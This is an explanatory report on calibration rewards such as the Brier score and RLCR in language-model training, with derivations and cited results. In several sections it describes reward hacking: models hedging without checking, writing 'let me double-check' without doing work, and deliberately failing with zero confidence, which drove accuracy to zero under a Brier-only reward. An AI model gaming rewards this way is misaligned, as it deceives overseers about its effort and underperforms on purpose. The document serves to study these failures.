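# Calibration rewards such as the Brier score as an incentive for language models to check their answers

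## What is a calibration reward, and why might it make a model check its work?

A calibration reward is a training signal that encourages a language model to state accurately how likely its answers are to be right. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text piece by piece. Training adjusts their parameters, the billions of numbers that determine which piece comes next. Calibration means the same here as in weather forecasting. If a well-calibrated model writes "70%" next to a hundred answers, about seventy of them are right.

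Researchers introduced calibration rewards to reduce overconfidence in models, but the rewards may also lead models to check their work. A model that must state how likely its answer is to be right earns more reward, on average, when that estimate is more accurate, and checking the work can improve the estimate. The model may instead learn only to express less confidence, without checking its work any more than before.

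### Why the usual reward favours guessing

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, get much of their skill at mathematics and programming from reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. The model writes several attempts at a question, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely, and this process repeats over thousands of questions. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm of this kind, weights each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the average for all attempts at the same question.

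This 1-or-0 reward is called the binary reward, and it encourages guessing. Suppose a model has one chance in ten of guessing a date correctly. The guess earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always the better policy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to an exam that gives no marks for a blank, where students bluff. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researcher Mehul Damani says "the model naturally learns to guess when it is unsure" in *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an article from MIT EECS, the university's computer science department.

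The binary reward gives a right answer 1 whether the model calls it certain or a guess, so nothing in the training corrects a model that calls every answer certain. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model of 7 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models of late 2026. They trained it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, and it got 63% right. When the researchers then added a sentence asking for its confidence between 0 and 100, it nearly always gave a number above 90. The untrained model was badly overconfident too, so the binary reward did not create the problem, but it did not correct it either. On six unfamiliar datasets, the gap between confidence and accuracy was somewhat wider after training, at 0.46 compared with 0.40 before.

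### Stated confidence and the Brier score

The remedy is to score the model's stated confidence, the probability of being right that it writes next to its answer. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, this written probability was typically better calibrated than the probabilities the models assign to the words they produce.

To reward stated confidence, a trainer needs a formula that makes honesty the best policy. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Take a model with a 70% chance of being right on some question, and let it state the confidence q. Its expected Brier score is

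0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The expected penalty, (q − 0.7)² + 0.21, is lowest at q = 0.7, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Stating 100% instead raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30. Statisticians call a formula with this property a proper scoring rule. The squaring is essential to it. If the penalty were the plain distance between confidence and outcome, it would average 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, and the model would learn to exaggerate.

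Damani and colleagues combined the Brier score with the binary reward in a method they named RLCR, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. Each answer earns its binary reward minus its Brier score:

reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)².

| | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 | 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 |
| Wrong answer | 0 − 0.9² = −0.81 | 0 − 0.2² = −0.04 |

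The binary reward would be 1 across the top row and 0 across the bottom. Under RLCR, a wrong answer lowers the reward substantially if the model is confident in it but very little if the model is doubtful, and a right answer earns most of its reward only if the model reports enough confidence in it. A right answer never earns less than 0 and a wrong one never earns more, whatever the confidence. Damani and colleagues prove the stronger result that the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and reports the true probability that it is correct.

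### From weather forecasts to RLCR

The score comes from the United States Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system", which meant issuing whatever forecast would score best in place of the one they believed. He showed the score at work on ten actual forecasts, made on occasions of which three brought rain. The forecasts scored 0.19, and a forecaster who had said "30%" all ten times would have scored 0.42. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice what the modern formula gives.)

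Adding a bonus for correctness is also an old idea. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies a closely similar scheme in work from 1966. In that scheme, the respondent offers several possible answers with a confidence for each and earns a fixed bonus if the correct one is among them.

The Brier score was used in reinforcement learning for language models before RLCR. *SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) first sampled a hundred responses to each training question and taught the model to imitate a confidence based on how many of them matched the correct answer. It then applied reinforcement learning with the reward 1 − 2 × (correctness − confidence)². A wrong answer at zero confidence earns 1, the same as a right answer at full confidence, so this reward does not itself favor correct answers.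 *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) treated confidence as a bet and used another proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. It generated the answers first and trained only the confidence, holding the answers fixed so that the reward could not make them worse.

RLCR, published in July 2025, trained reasoning and calibration together. Tan and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, it was the first method to do this successfully with reinforcement learning. Its reward formula, correctness minus the Brier score, is also the starting point for *RL-ARC* (October 2026), which additionally uses confidence stated about the reasoning process.

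### A reason to find out, and a way around it

Once a model has written its answer to a multiplication problem, the answer is either right or wrong, even if the model gives it a 70% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues explain in a footnote that this uncertainty is that of a predictor with limited information and computation. If the probability reflects how much work the model has done so far, more work can change it, hence the hope that a calibration reward will lead the model to check its answer.

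Under the binary reward, a check raises the reward only when it turns a wrong answer into a right one. Under RLCR, a check can also raise the reward without changing the answer, because the model can move its confidence closer to 100% if the answer is right or 0% if it is wrong. A wrong answer stated with 60% confidence carries a penalty of 0.36. If a check exposes the error and the model lowers its confidence to 5%, the penalty falls to 0.0025.

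The RLCR format includes a step where the model can check its work. The model writes its reasoning, then its answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, and finally its confidence. Because the analysis comes after the answer, an error found there can lower the confidence but can no longer be fixed. The prompt for HotpotQA also tells the model to list specific uncertainties and not to suggest fixes. Only a check made earlier, during the reasoning, can correct the answer as well.

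A calibration reward may not make a model check its work, because the model can collect much of the reward without checking. The two measures that researchers report most often help show how. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The table shows ten answers, six of them right, with three ways of assigning confidence to them.

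| Answers | Outcome | Sorting model | Always 60% | Always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 6–7 | right | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 8–10 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| **ECE** | | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Average Brier score** | | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| **Average RLCR reward** | | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The sorting model gives five answers a confidence of 0.8, and four of them are right. It gives the other five 0.4, and two of them are right. Confidence equals accuracy in both groups, so its ECE is zero. AUROC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of the 24 pairs, the two are tied in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71.

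The model that always gives 60% confidence also has an ECE of zero, although its confidence carries no information about any particular answer. It earns 0.36, nine tenths of what the sorting model earns. A model that starts out always certain gains 0.16 by learning its overall success rate, and only another 0.04 from resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The sorting model is mediocre, though. A model that separated the ten answers perfectly would earn 0.60, but sorting that well is much harder than learning to give a flat 60%.

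Brier advised forecasters without skill to state the long-run frequency of rain every time. He used "hedging" to mean giving a forecast other than the one the forecaster believes. In this report, hedging means lowering stated confidence towards the average success rate without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which a model can do honestly.

### Checking, reading out and hedging

A model can also earn the reward for sorting without checking its work. Suppose it has to multiply 47 by 86. It splits the problem into 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, but adds these incorrectly and gets 3,942 instead of 4,042.

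*Checking* is work that produces new information about whether the answer is right. For example, the model might calculate 50 × 86 = 4,300, subtract 3 × 86 = 258 and get 4,042. If this differs from its earlier result, at least one of them must be wrong. If the model can still change its answer, it can find the error and correct it, and giving 4,042 with 95% confidence earns a reward of 0.9975. If it can no longer change its answer, it can lower its confidence to 5%.

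*Reading out* means reporting a signal of correctness that is already present in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each word). The model writes that a carry may have gone wrong and states 30%, which loses only 0.09 if the answer is wrong, but it does no new arithmetic. The 30% may still be a good estimate if the internal signal tends to be weaker when the model has made a mistake.

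A model that *hedges* would state 60% confidence in its answer of 3,942, because it gets about six in ten such products right, and it would state 60% for the next product too.

A low AUROC reveals hedging, but a high one doesn't show whether the model checked its answer or only reported the confidence it already had, since both give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. The model's wording doesn't settle the question either, because a model can write "let me double-check" and then do no calculation.

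Reading out is a serious rival explanation for good calibration, because training can produce good calibration even where checking is impossible. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering them, so there was no answer to check. On questions close to the training data, the predictions came to track true accuracy. In other domains they tracked consistency, which is how strongly the model's answers concentrate on one option. Consistency is a useful sign, but it fails for errors that a model makes every time. If a model makes the same slip on every attempt at 47 × 86 and always gets the wrong answer 3,942, a confidence based on consistency will be high. Working out the product another way would expose the mistake.

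## How much does the reward pay for a check, and how much for hedging?

Suppose a model has written an answer, and the answer has a probability p of being right. The binary reward is then p on average, whatever confidence the model states. Under RLCR the average also depends on the stated confidence. If the model states p, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − p)² and a wrong one earns −p². Weighting the two by their probabilities gives

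p × [1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − p) × (−p²) = p − p(1 − p) = p².

Damani and colleagues write out the left-hand side in an appendix and plot it, but the short form is easier to work with. If the model states a confidence q other than p, its average reward falls by the squared difference between them, to p² − (q − p)².

Both halves of their theorem follow from this expression. The expected reward is highest when confidence is honest, because (q − p)² is zero only at q = p, and when the model gives the most likely answer, because p² rises with p. The second half, which they call the correctness incentive, holds as long as the weight on the Brier term is not too large relative to the bonus for a right answer.

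The theorem takes the probability attached to each answer as given. It compares different answers and confidence levels, but doesn't compare stopping now with working a little longer, so calculating how much a check adds to the reward takes another step.

### A check that leaves the answer as it is

A check raises the probability that the answer is correct if it goes well and lowers it if it goes badly. These changes must average to zero, because otherwise p, the estimate before the check, would have been wrong. A check that cannot change the answer therefore adds nothing to the average binary reward, which stays at p.

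Under RLCR the model earns the square of the new probability, and squares do not cancel out. The gain is the average of the squared new probability minus p². Since the new probability averages p, this difference is its variance:

gain from the check = variance of the probability after the check.

If an answer has probability p = 0.6 of being right, and a check passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, then out of 100 such answers, 54 of the 60 right ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones pass. An answer that passes is therefore right with probability 54/66, or 0.82, and one that fails is right with probability 6/34, or 0.18. The average RLCR reward after the check is 0.66 × 0.82² + 0.34 × 0.18², or 0.452 with unrounded probabilities. Without the check it is 0.6² = 0.36, so the check raises the average reward by about 0.092.

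A perfect check would move the probability to 1 or 0 and raise the expected Brier reward by p(1 − p), which is 0.24 here. RLCR penalizes an empty check only if it inflates the model's confidence. A model that writes "verified" after every answer without doing any work gains nothing if it keeps its confidence at 60%, and loses 0.22², or about 0.048, if it raises its confidence to 82%.

Reading out a signal that the model's activations already hold raises the expected reward by the variance that the signal produces in the probability, just as a new calculation would. Suppose such a signal separates answers with p = 0.6 into two equal groups, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. Reading it out adds 0.04. If the check's errors are unrelated to the signal's, the same check then adds another 0.069, compared with 0.092 without the signal, so a model that reads its own signals well gains less from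 checking.

### Hedging pays first

In the earlier table of ten answers, six of them right, stating 60% throughout instead of 100% raised the reward by 0.16 without any check. This is nearly twice the gain from the check. How the two gains compare depends heavily on the difficulty of the question.

| True chance of being right | Gain from stating it in place of 100% | Gain from the check afterwards |
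|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.038 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.092 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.022 |

On hard questions, an overconfident model gains about seventeen times as much reward by lowering its confidence as by running the check. On easy questions, the check raises the reward twice as much as correcting the confidence does, although both gains are small.

Hedging, however, raises the reward only until the stated confidence matches the success rate. Lowering confidence further reduces the reward, and the model can then gain only by distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones or by answering better. We should therefore expect a model to become less confident early in training and to learn to check later, if at all.

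### A check that leads to a new answer

If an answer fails a check during the model's reasoning, the model can still replace it. In the same example, if the model replaces every failed answer with a new one that is right half the time, the 34 failures out of 100 become 17 right answers instead of 6, and accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

| What the model does | Average binary reward | Average RLCR reward |
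|---|---|---|
| No check, states 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| No check, states 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Checks, keeps the answer, states 82% or 18% | 0.60 | 0.452 |
| Checks, replaces failures, always states 100% | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Checks, replaces failures, states 82% or 50% | 0.71 | 0.527 |

For a model that already states 60% confidence, the check with replacement adds about 0.167 to the expected reward under RLCR, about 50% more than the 0.11 it adds under the binary reward.

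In the fourth row, a model that always states 100% gains 0.22 from the same check under RLCR, more than the calibrated model gains. This is because, at any stated confidence q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one. Turning an error into a right answer therefore adds 2 to the reward at full confidence, 1.2 at 60%, and 0.4 at 20%. An overconfident model can lose less reward on its errors by either correcting them or hedging, but once it has hedged, correcting them adds less reward.

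RLCR rewards improvement least on hard questions. A calibrated model's expected reward under RLCR is p², where p is its chance of being right, so raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. The binary reward adds 0.10 for the same improvement. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 under RLCR and 0.10 under the binary reward. In general, RLCR rewards an improvement from a to b more than the binary reward does only if a + b is above 1.

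The information a check produces can make up some of the difference, but not always all of it. Suppose the answer has a probability p of 0.1 of being correct, the check is as reliable as before, and a replacement is right one time in five. Checking then raises accuracy from 0.10 to 0.218. The expected binary reward rises by 0.118, but the expected RLCR reward rises by only 0.038. When p is at least one half, RLCR always rewards a check that does not lower accuracy at least as much as the binary reward does. Below one half, it can reward such a check much less. A trainer who adopts RLCR to encourage checking should therefore expect a weaker incentive on questions the model usually gets wrong.

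### A price for each token

So far the check has carried no penalty. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a trainer may deduct a small amount c from the reward for each token. A check of n tokens then raises the total reward only if its gain before the deduction exceeds n × c.

Suppose a check takes 1,000 tokens and each token carries a penalty of 0.0001, for a total of 0.10. In the main example, the check is then no longer worthwhile if the model must keep its answer, because the gain of 0.092 is smaller than the penalty. If the model can replace its answer, the check is worthwhile under both rewards, but only barely under the binary one. At 0.00012 per token, it is worthwhile only under RLCR. For the hard question with p = 0.1, by contrast, a check with a total penalty of 0.10 is worthwhile only under the binary reward.

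RLCR has no per-token penalty. Damani and colleagues only capped response length, at 1,536 tokens for HotpotQA and 4,096 for mathematics. Their results allow a rough estimate of the per-token penalty that would cancel the benefit of written analysis. On HotpotQA, the trained model used 249 tokens on average and had a Brier score of 0.21. When they told it to skip the analysis of its uncertainty, it used 113 tokens and scored 0.23, with almost the same accuracy. The analysis therefore improved the Brier score by 0.02 for 136 extra tokens, or about 0.00015 per token. Rounding alone could make the true figure half or one and a half times as large, but even a modest length penalty would have removed the incentive to write the analysis.

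Without a penalty for checking, every informative check raises the expected reward under RLCR, however weak the check is. A perfectly rational model would keep checking until it reached the length limit or had nothing left to learn. If a trained model checks little, it may have no good check available, or training may not have found one. A lack of reward for checks under RLCR is unlikely to be the reason.

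### Paying forecasters to find things out

Economists have studied the same problem with human forecasters. A proper scoring rule can still offer too little reward for the research that would improve the forecast. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) credits Osband (1989) as the first to treat scoring rules as an incentive to seek more information. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) describes Osband's model, in which the forecaster works to reduce the variance of a forecast and the best rule under the model's constraints is quadratic, like the Brier score.

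Neyman's thesis includes a model, from joint work with Noarov and Weinberg (2021), for calculating precisely how much work an expert will do under a quadratic rule. The expert has to state the probability that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow, and may flip it as often as they like today at a fixed cost per flip. All biases are equally likely at the start, so after n flips with k heads the expert's estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The expert flips again whenever the expected gain in score exceeds the cost.

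Under the Brier score, the gain from one more flip is again a variance, equal to x(1 − x)/(n + 3)² after n flips with an estimate of x. If each flip deducts 0.0001 from the expert's payoff, an expert whose estimate stays near one half stops after about 47 flips, and one whose estimate stays near 0.1 stops after about 27. When the deduction is small, cutting it to a quarter doubles the number of flips, but the typical error shrinks only with the square root of that number. To halve the error, the trainer must therefore cut the deduction to a sixteenth or multiply the reward by sixteen.

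Neyman and colleagues draw a parallel with weather forecasting, where each run of a simulation takes computing time and the share of runs with rain becomes the forecast. A language model can similarly solve the same problem several times and count how often the answers agree, but this misses errors it makes every time.

Neyman and colleagues also rank the scoring rules, after putting them on a common scale where an expert who knows nothing earns 0 and one who knows the coin's bias exactly earns 1 on average. They derive an index that predicts the expert's error when flips are cheap, and simulations at higher costs agree with it. The quadratic rule is close to optimal only if the measure of error is dominated by rare, very large misses. For the average squared error, the logarithmic rule does better, and so does a rule that penalises confident mistakes even more harshly. But the paper's formula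 implies that the squared error is only about 9% higher under the quadratic rule than under the logarithmic one. This gives a trainer little reason to give up the Brier score, especially since the logarithmic rule's unlimited penalty conflicts with the correctness incentive.

Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, explain when each rule is best. They limit the average score and look for the rule that guarantees the largest worst-case gain from new information. The gain from a small piece of information depends on how sharply the expected score curves at the current estimate. For p², the quadratic rule, this curvature is the same everywhere, and no smooth rule within the limit has a higher minimum. The quadratic rule is therefore the unique optimum if the forecaster will make many small refinements of an unknown kind.

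If the forecaster learns a coin's bias by flipping it, the logarithmic rule gives a better incentive than the quadratic rule. A flip moves an estimate near 0 or 1 less than it moves one near the middle, and the logarithmic rule's expected score curves more sharply towards the ends by just enough to compensate. A trainer rarely knows in advance what kinds of checks a model will come up with. This favors the quadratic rule, unless the model checks mainly by sampling its answer again, which is similar to flipping a coin.

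### A rule that pays only for the check

The quadratic and logarithmic rules both do clearly worse than the best rule when the designer knows the forecaster's starting estimate. Li and colleagues study a forecaster whose only decision is whether to do the research. They look for the rule that gives the largest gain from doing it, with every score between 0 and 1. The best rule has an expected score shaped like a V, with its lowest point at the starting estimate. Chen and Yu also arrive at a V, under a different limit on scores.

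For the worked example, such a rule gives the model two thirds for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one if it states 60% or more. If it states less than 60%, it gets 1 for a wrong answer and nothing for a right one. Without a check, the model averages 0.4 whichever side it picks. With the check, it picks the better side each time and averages 0.64. The check therefore raises the average reward by 0.24, about 2.6 times the 0.092 it adds under the Brier score on the same scale.

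Under the V-shaped rule, however, hedging doesn't increase the reward. A model earns 0.4 whether it states 100% or 60%. The Brier score, by contrast, gives an overconfident model 0.16 for hedging and then another 0.092 for checking.

The V-shaped rule's relative advantage grows as checks get weaker. Suppose a check moves the probability from 0.60 to either 0.62 or 0.58, with equal chances. The check raises the expected reward by 0.02² = 0.0004 under the Brier score and by about 0.017 under the V-shaped rule, roughly forty times as much. Li and colleagues prove more generally that where the best rule yields a gain of g, the quadratic rule may yield as little as g².

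There are good reasons not to simply replace the Brier score with a V-shaped rule. The rule above gives the same reward for a stated confidence of 61% as for 99%, so the model learns only whether its chance of success is above or below 60%. Mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule restores an incentive to state the exact number, as Li and colleagues note, but the incentive is weak. The V's lowest point must also be in the right place, which depends on the model's chance of success. That chance differs from question to question and changes during training, so the trainer would have to keep estimating it. Li and colleagues show that, for a designer who does not know the starting estimate, the quadratic rule's guarantee is within a constant factor of the best that any single rule can offer, although their proof allows a factor as large as 32.

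### Threshold scoring

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring scheme for language model tests that has a similar kink. Each question states a threshold t and instructs the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75, and 9 at t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Some exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers in a comparable way.

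An answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which simplifies to (p − t)/(1 − t). This is positive only if p exceeds t. A model that abstains when it should therefore earns

max(0, (p − t)/(1 − t)).

This function is flat below the threshold t and a straight line above it. A check has value only if it might move the probability across t, because otherwise the possible gains and losses again cancel out. For the worked example, with the answer held fixed, the values are as follows.

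| Threshold | Reward without the check | Reward with the check | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Regardless of what the check finds, the model answers at t = 0.1 and abstains at t = 0.9. The gain from checking is largest when the threshold t equals the starting probability of 0.6. The amounts are not directly comparable with RLCR's, because the gap between the best and worst rewards widens as t rises, but the pattern does not depend on the scale.

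Threshold scoring and RLCR are in fact closely related. Multiply the threshold reward by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t. An answer then earns p − t on average. Now draw the threshold at random between 0 and 1 for each question, and let the model answer whenever t is below p. Averaged over all thresholds, it earns

∫₀ᵖ (p − t) dt = p²/2,

which is half the RLCR reward. In expectation, RLCR is threshold scoring spread evenly over every possible threshold. It pays something for any informative check, wherever the probability starts, and for the same reason it pays less for a particular check than a well-placed threshold would.

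Rewarding a model around a single threshold can leave it poorly calibrated. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a related reward, which gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for abstaining. When they asked it for a confidence on HotpotQA and told it never to abstain, its expected calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. They think this is because such a reward only teaches the model whether its confidence exceeds the threshold. They add that a model that learns to abstain on difficult questions may miss the chance to get better at them.

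### Where a model in training differs from a forecaster

The forecaster in these theories knows the scoring rule and, before starting any research, works out what it is likely to reveal and compares the expected gain with the cost. A model in training need not do any of this. The RLCR prompts include an instruction to give a confidence between 0 and 1 but never mention the Brier score. Training can make checks more common only if some attempts already contain one and those attempts receive noticeably more reward than the others. Even then, the extra reward may not be credited to the tokens that make up the check.

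A handful of attempts is too few to show that checking raises the reward. In the worked example with a fixed answer, the check raises the average reward by 0.092, but the reward of a single attempt has a standard deviation of about 0.6 because luck decides whether the answer is right. If attempts are independent, the difference reaches two standard errors after about 330 attempts with the check and as many without it. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 attempts at each of 20,000 questions on HotpotQA, which is enough to detect such a difference if real checks were reasonably common from the start. Learning to lower the stated confidence doesn't depend on a similar condition, because the attempts already differ in the confidence they state.

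The forecaster also draws the right conclusion from the evidence, whereas a model may overreact to its own check, for instance by stating 100% confidence after every pass and 0% after every failure. In the worked example, this cuts the value of the check from 0.092 to 0.06. With a less reliable check, overreacting can turn the gain into a loss. Learning to check and learning how far to trust the check are separate tasks, and a model gets the full gain under RLCR only if it learns both.

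Most of the theory assumes that forecasters care about their average payment and not its spread. Liu and Saona (2026) drop this assumption in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*. In their example, an analyst believes that a project will succeed with probability 0.75 and receives 100 × [1 − (report − outcome)²]. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 0.5 pays 75 in either case. A sufficiently cautious analyst prefers the certain 75, so the quadratic rule is no longer proper for this analyst.

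Risk aversion can also raise or lower the incentive to do research. Liu and Saona analyze a simple rule that gives a reward of 1 for correctly naming the likelier outcome. A risk-neutral forecaster would give up at most 0.25 for a signal that reveals the outcome with certainty. A moderately risk-averse forecaster would give up as much as 0.263, but for an extremely risk-averse one the amount falls towards zero.

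Reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, so in principle it is risk-neutral. The usual form of GRPO departs from this slightly because it divides each attempt's advantage over its group by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but Damani and colleagues left that step out. If some other part of the training introduced risk aversion, RLCR would push the stated confidence q towards zero, not one half, because the gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer is 2q, which vanishes only at q = 0. The result would look like hedging but leave the model underconfident.

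The assumption that forecasters cannot influence what they forecast holds for a meteorologist predicting rain, but it is the assumption that fits a language model worst. The model writes the answer whose correctness it then predicts, and correctness is easy to predict when the answer is certain to be wrong.

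## When does a calibration reward pay for giving up?

If a trainer drops the binary reward and uses only the negative of the Brier score, a model can get the maximum reward of 0 by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. It gets the same reward for a right answer with 100% confidence. If it makes a real attempt with probability p of being right and states p as its confidence, its average reward is −p(1 − p), which is −0.09 at p = 0.9 and −0.25 at p = 0.5. The model therefore gets more reward for nonsense than for a real attempt at any question it isn't certain to get right.

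The logarithmic rule has the same flaw when used alone. It gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. An honest attempt therefore averages −0.33 at p = 0.9 and −0.69 at p = 0.5, while a nonsense answer given with zero confidence again earns 0.

Both rules are still proper, which stops a model from misstating its chance of being right but not from lowering that chance on purpose. Tan and colleagues call such deliberate failure "confidence reward hacking". It includes refusals such as "Unknown" if the grader marks them wrong.

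### Conditions for a safe reward

Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. The average reward is then

E(q, p) = p × f(q) + (1 − p) × g(q).

Tan and colleagues require three properties of a reward that a model cannot exploit by giving up:

- **Interpretability:** f(q) rises with q, and g(q) falls.
- **Proper scoring:** for every p, E(q, p) is highest at q = p.
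- **Best effort:** E(p, p), the average reward of an honest model, rises with p.

The best-effort property rules out giving up. Suppose an honest model earned more with a 20% chance of being right than with a 40% chance. A model with a 40% chance could then earn the higher reward by answering properly half the time, writing nonsense the other half, and stating 20% confidence every time. Tan and colleagues prove that interpretability follows from proper scoring, so it adds no further restriction.

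Their main theorem turns the definition into a short test. If E(q, p) is highest at q = p, its slope there must be zero, so p × f′(p) + (1 − p) × g′(p) = 0. Rearranging this shows that f′(q)/(q − 1) and g′(q)/q are the same function, h(q). A reward passes the test if

1. this common function h(q) exists,
2. h(q) ≤ 0 at every confidence, and
3. f(0) ≥ g(0), taking both as limits when q approaches 0.

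Passing guarantees only weak forms of the three properties: f and the honest reward never fall as their arguments rise, and no report scores higher than the honest one. If h(q) is negative for every q, the three properties hold in full. The binary reward passes only in the weak sense because it ignores confidence.

The last condition is enough to ensure best effort because the honest reward has slope f(p) − g(p). This gap is smallest at zero confidence, so a trainer only needs to check it there. With the Brier score alone, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward fails the condition. Under RLCR both earn 0, which just meets it.

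### How much weight can the Brier term have?

Suppose the reward is correctness minus k times the Brier score. RLCR uses k = 1. When a model reports zero confidence, a right answer earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so k must be at most 1 to keep wrong answers from earning more than right ones. A model that has probability p of being right, and reports p as its confidence, earns p − kp(1 − p) on average.

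| Chance of being right | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Gives up, states 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving up is the better policy whenever p is below 1 − 1/k, which is one half for k = 2 and three quarters for k = 4. Some trainers may want a model to give up occasionally, for instance where a false answer does more harm than no answer. With a weight of k = 1.25, giving up would be better only when p is below 20%.

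Raising the weight k also makes a check more valuable, but giving up can still earn a higher reward than checking. If the answer stays fixed, a check adds k times the variance it produces in the probability that the answer is right. For a question with p = 0.3, the check from the earlier example, which passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, adds 0.064 at k = 1 and 0.254 at k = 4. But at k = 4, an honest model that checks and keeps its answer still averages −0.29, while nonsense earns 0 without any work. Even an answer that passes the check has only a 56% chance of being right, well below the 75% needed to break even.

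The same limit applies to other formulas. If rewards are scaled so that a right answer given with full confidence earns 1 and giving up earns 0, an honest model averages p after a perfect check. When best effort holds, the model averages at least 0 without the check, so the check can add at most p. With a Brier term of weight k, a perfect check adds kp(1 − p), which exceeds p only when p is below 1 − 1/k, the same range in which giving up earns more than trying.

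Multiplying the whole reward by a constant does not solve this problem, because it makes a check more valuable relative to a per-token penalty but not relative to a right answer. Lowering k to 0.5 helps, since raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 then adds 0.065 to the reward, compared with 0.03 under RLCR. But it also halves the value of every check that leaves the answer unchanged.

### What happened in training

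Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on small models, most extensively on Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters. They used two math datasets, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, as well as HotpotQA and a variant they call HotpotQA-Modified. Each HotpotQA question comes with ten passages, two of them relevant, and the variant removes two passages at random. A question in the variant counts as easy if both relevant passages remain, medium if one does, and hard if neither does.

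| Accuracy after training | Binary reward | k = 1 (RLCR) | k = 2 | Brier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.657 | 0.650 | 0.651 | 0.000 |
| BigMath | 0.674 | 0.668 | 0.671 | 0.000 |
| DeepMath-103K | 0.424 | 0.406 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| HotpotQA-Modified | 0.420 | 0.417 | 0.286 | 0.000 |
| – easy | 0.627 | 0.632 | 0.530 | 0.000 |
| – medium | 0.425 | 0.418 | 0.232 | 0.000 |
| – hard | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.096 | 0.000 |

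When the Brier score was the only reward, the model stopped answering correctly on all four datasets, but its calibration was almost perfect. On BigMath, its expected calibration error was 0.005, compared with 0.024 for RLCR, and its Brier score was 0.0002, compared with 0.153.

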